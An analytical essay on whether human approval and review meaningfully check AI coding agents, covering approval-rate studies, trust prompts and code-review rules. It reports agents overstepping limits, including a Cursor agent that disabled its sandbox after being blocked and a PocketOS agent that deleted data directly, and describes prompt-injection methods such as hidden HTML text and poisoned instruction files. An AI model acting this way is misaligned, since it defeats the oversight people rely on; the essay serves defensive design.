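Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. Most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. A better test is whether users notice a dangerous command.

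Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that auto mode missed, so using both would have blocked 943 (89.6%).

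Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with auto mode. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The rate for developers at work could be higher or lower than 13.6%, but these limitations don't easily explain the decline over a session.

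The result for auto mode is less certain. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than Anthropic's employees wanted. Some of those actions were in the test set because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do catch such actions. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Many developers avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Others click "don't ask again", an option that has saved passwords in settings files.

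In *Stop asking me* (2026), an engineer describes Claude Code asking for the fourteenth time, during a production release, whether it could read some logs. The engineer had already approved this several times in the same session, and now recommends allowing every shell command except those on a blocklist. That removes the interruptions, but blocklists are weak protection, as Anthropic found when it blocked one command and Guan pointed out another way to get the same information.

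Incident response has the same problem. In *AI Agents for Incident Response*, slides for a 2026 conference of reliability engineers, Budichenko writes that human oversight "doesn't work" because people "rubber-stamp AI suggestions". Budichenko gives no measurements to support this, and still advises against letting an agent take high-risk actions without approval. The two positions are compatible if people are asked for approval rarely enough that they pay attention to each request.

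Some evidence suggests that users pay attention to larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan covers a whole piece of work, and users can tell whether it is what they wanted. But they may reject it because they prefer another approach, so the 39% shows that they read plans, not that they would spot an attack in one. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all coding, but personally checks each code review that Claude writes before it goes to another team.

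None of these figures measures how well people review pull requests written by agents. GitHub's figures on how many of these pull requests developers merge don't show how closely anyone read them. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the security rules for companies that handle card payments, describes code review as tiring and most effective in small amounts. If so, reviews would get worse as agents produce more code, but this prediction still needs testing.

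### The prompt to trust a project

When a developer first opens a project, coding tools often ask whether they trust it. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that in October 2026 the company Forever Security published attacks on the browsers built into five AI coding tools. In three of the tools, a developer who opened a malicious project and clicked a link the assistant offered could expose files from anywhere on the disk, including login keys.

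Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the developer would already have agreed to trust the project. Forever's Gal Weizman answered that AI tools are unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'", and that the trust prompt therefore doesn't protect users.

The vendors have a point, because building a project normally means running its author's code, and somebody has to decide whether to run it. But the prompt appears when the developer knows least about the project, and one click approves everything that happens afterwards. VS Code and Claude Desktop also tried to keep local pages inside the project folder, though the attack got past that check, so their makers evidently meant trusted projects to have some limits. Anthropic's position may not have been entirely consistent, since it declined the report Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one Noma Security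 filed a day later. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October.

### What the person sees and what the agent reads

Even a careful person can approve the wrong thing if the agent reads different text from the text that person reviewed. Fendley and colleagues describe two ways this can happen when only a maintainer can start the agent.

An attacker can hide instructions for the agent in text that the page doesn't display, such as an HTML comment or zero-width characters. The maintainer reads a short, sensible issue and starts the agent, which also receives the hidden text. Guan's attack on Copilot worked this way, as did the 43 attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census. Forever found a similar problem in Cursor, where a web page showed a harmless-looking "Start setup" button with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer could approve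 it with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox blocked the first attempt, but the agent then disabled the sandbox and tried again.

A tool can close the gap between what the person sees and what the agent receives by showing the person the agent's exact input, or by removing from that input whatever the page doesn't display. Neither measure helps if the person skims a long issue and misses a visible instruction.

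In the other, the attacker posts something harmless, waits for approval, and changes it before the agent reads it. Security engineers call this a gap between "time of check" and "time of use". The remedy is to save the approved text and give the agent that copy. Anthropic's action now ignores edits made after the workflow starts, but an attacker could presumably still edit an issue in the shorter gap between a maintainer reading it and starting the agent.

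Code is easier to protect from changes after approval because every version has its own identifier, so a platform can tie an approval to one version. But an approved command may download a file from the internet, and whoever controls that file can change it later without changing the command.

### Who counts as the second person

Many teams require someone other than the author to approve a change, so that no one can alter the software alone. When an agent writes the code, the platform needs a rule for who counts as the author. If only the agent counts, the person who gave it the task can approve the change, and nobody else has to review it.

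Someone who asks Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but GitHub doesn't count that approval towards the required number. GitLab, which calls pull requests merge requests, records the person who started the agent as the author, and by default authors can't approve their own merge requests. GitLab's *Composite Identity* says this design is meant to stop people from approving changes they asked an agent to make.

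GitLab's protection has some gaps:

- If an agent starts automatically, GitLab records only the agent's account on its commits. The person who set up the agent could then presumably approve its work.
- According to GitLab's *Merge request approval rules*, people who add commits to somebody else's merge request can approve it unless the project forbids this. A developer could therefore have an agent add code to a colleague's merge request and then approve the whole.
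- A maintainer can create an access token with its own bot account, open a merge request through it and approve the change personally. GitLab's *Merge requests*, a request for stronger controls, points out that GitLab can't know who controls the bot.
- Administrators can also exempt chosen bots from approval policies, as GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* explains. This is a deliberate exception for routine automation, but it would be risky for an agent that reads outsiders' text.

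The platforms differ more on whether an agent can approve changes. Since September 2026, GitHub has let Copilot's approval count towards a repository's required reviews, according to its *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and GitHub cancels the approval if someone adds new commits. A GitLab proposal would let its review agent, Duo, approve changes, and each organisation would decide whether the approval counts. In September, GitLab still described Duo's reviews only as feedback.

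Copilot's new power to approve changes is riskier because it reads AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and similar instruction files from the branch under review. GitHub explains that it does this so that developers can test changes to those files before merging. Someone who submits a change can therefore write instructions for the reviewer whose approval may allow the merge. Isbarov and colleagues misled other review agents through such files. They didn't test Copilot's approvals, but a team that turns them on should at least require a person to approve changes to instruction files and workflows.

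### What the security standards require

SLSA, a standard for protecting software supply chains, has four levels for source code. At the highest level, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change on a protected branch. SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human, so Copilot's approval can't count as one of the two. If an agent writes the change and no person counts as its author, two people have to review it.

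SLSA also covers both gaps between people and agents. It requires reviewers to see clearly what the change will do and to review the final version, including anything added during review.

As an exception, an organisation can let a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, which updates a project's third-party packages, merge changes without review by two people, provided that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An outsider who writes an issue can alter what a language-model agent does without altering its code. Such an agent might therefore meet the letter of the condition, but exempting it from review would defeat the condition's purpose.

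The payment-card standard is looser. It requires custom software to be reviewed before release, but the review can be manual or automated. Only manual reviews need management's approval and a reviewer other than the author. A company might argue that a review agent counts as an automated process and needs no second person. A separate requirement to divide roles so that only reviewed and approved changes reach production makes that argument harder. Its stated aim is that two people would have to collude to hide something.

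The PCI Security Standards Council has since published *AI Principles*, which is non-binding guidance. It advises against letting AI give management-level approval, because an AI system can't take responsibility, though an agent may still supply information for a person's decision. It also advises against fully automating the path from writing code to deploying it. For software patches, it allows anything from a blanket approval to a separate decision for each system, depending on the risk, so a company could follow the guidance with very little human review.

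### When the same model writes and reviews

In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. A few days later it announced that Copilot could approve pull requests, and mentioned no exception for those written by bots. If a project requires only one approval, a developer might therefore be able to ask Copilot for a change and merge it on Copilot's approval, with no second person involved.

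If the same model writes and reviews code, it is likely to miss the same flaws both times. The experiments by Gong and colleagues fit this but don't prove it. Their attacking agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5, and its revised code fooled Claude Sonnet 5 more often than GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 may have been the better reviewer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to repeat the test with GPT-5.5 as the attacker as well.

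The information a reviewer sees may matter as much as which model it is. Auto mode uses one Claude model to check another, but the checking model sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because an attacker may have written them. Adding this material back made the checks less accurate. Likewise, a code reviewer that has a fresh context and doesn't see the author's arguments should be more independent than one that continues the author's conversation.

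Changing the model doesn't remove every shared weakness, though. If the writing agent and the review agent load the same poisoned instruction file, one attack can mislead both. A second agent also can't be held accountable for the change, however good it is.

### Where approval is worth the delay

When an agent needs a person's approval before it runs, an attack that depends on the agent fails unless someone approves the run, however persuasive the text. No filter or better model can offer the same protection. No agent would have read the issues used against Cline and Gemini CLI until a maintainer chose to act on them. The maintainer doesn't need to recognise an attack, only to reserve the agent for requests that are worth the work.

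Requiring a maintainer to start each run by hand also makes it harder for an attacker to keep retrying. An agent that responds to every new issue automatically would process every attempt, but a maintainer would probably notice after a few.

Approval before an action works best when the action is rare and hard to reverse, such as deleting a database or publishing a release. A few minutes' delay is then minor compared with the possible damage, and the person hasn't already clicked through fifty similar approval requests. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with auto mode on.

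The approval step also has to be somewhere the agent can't bypass it. At PocketOS, the agent went straight to the hosting company, which could have required a person to confirm the deletion through a separate login, whichever program sent the request.
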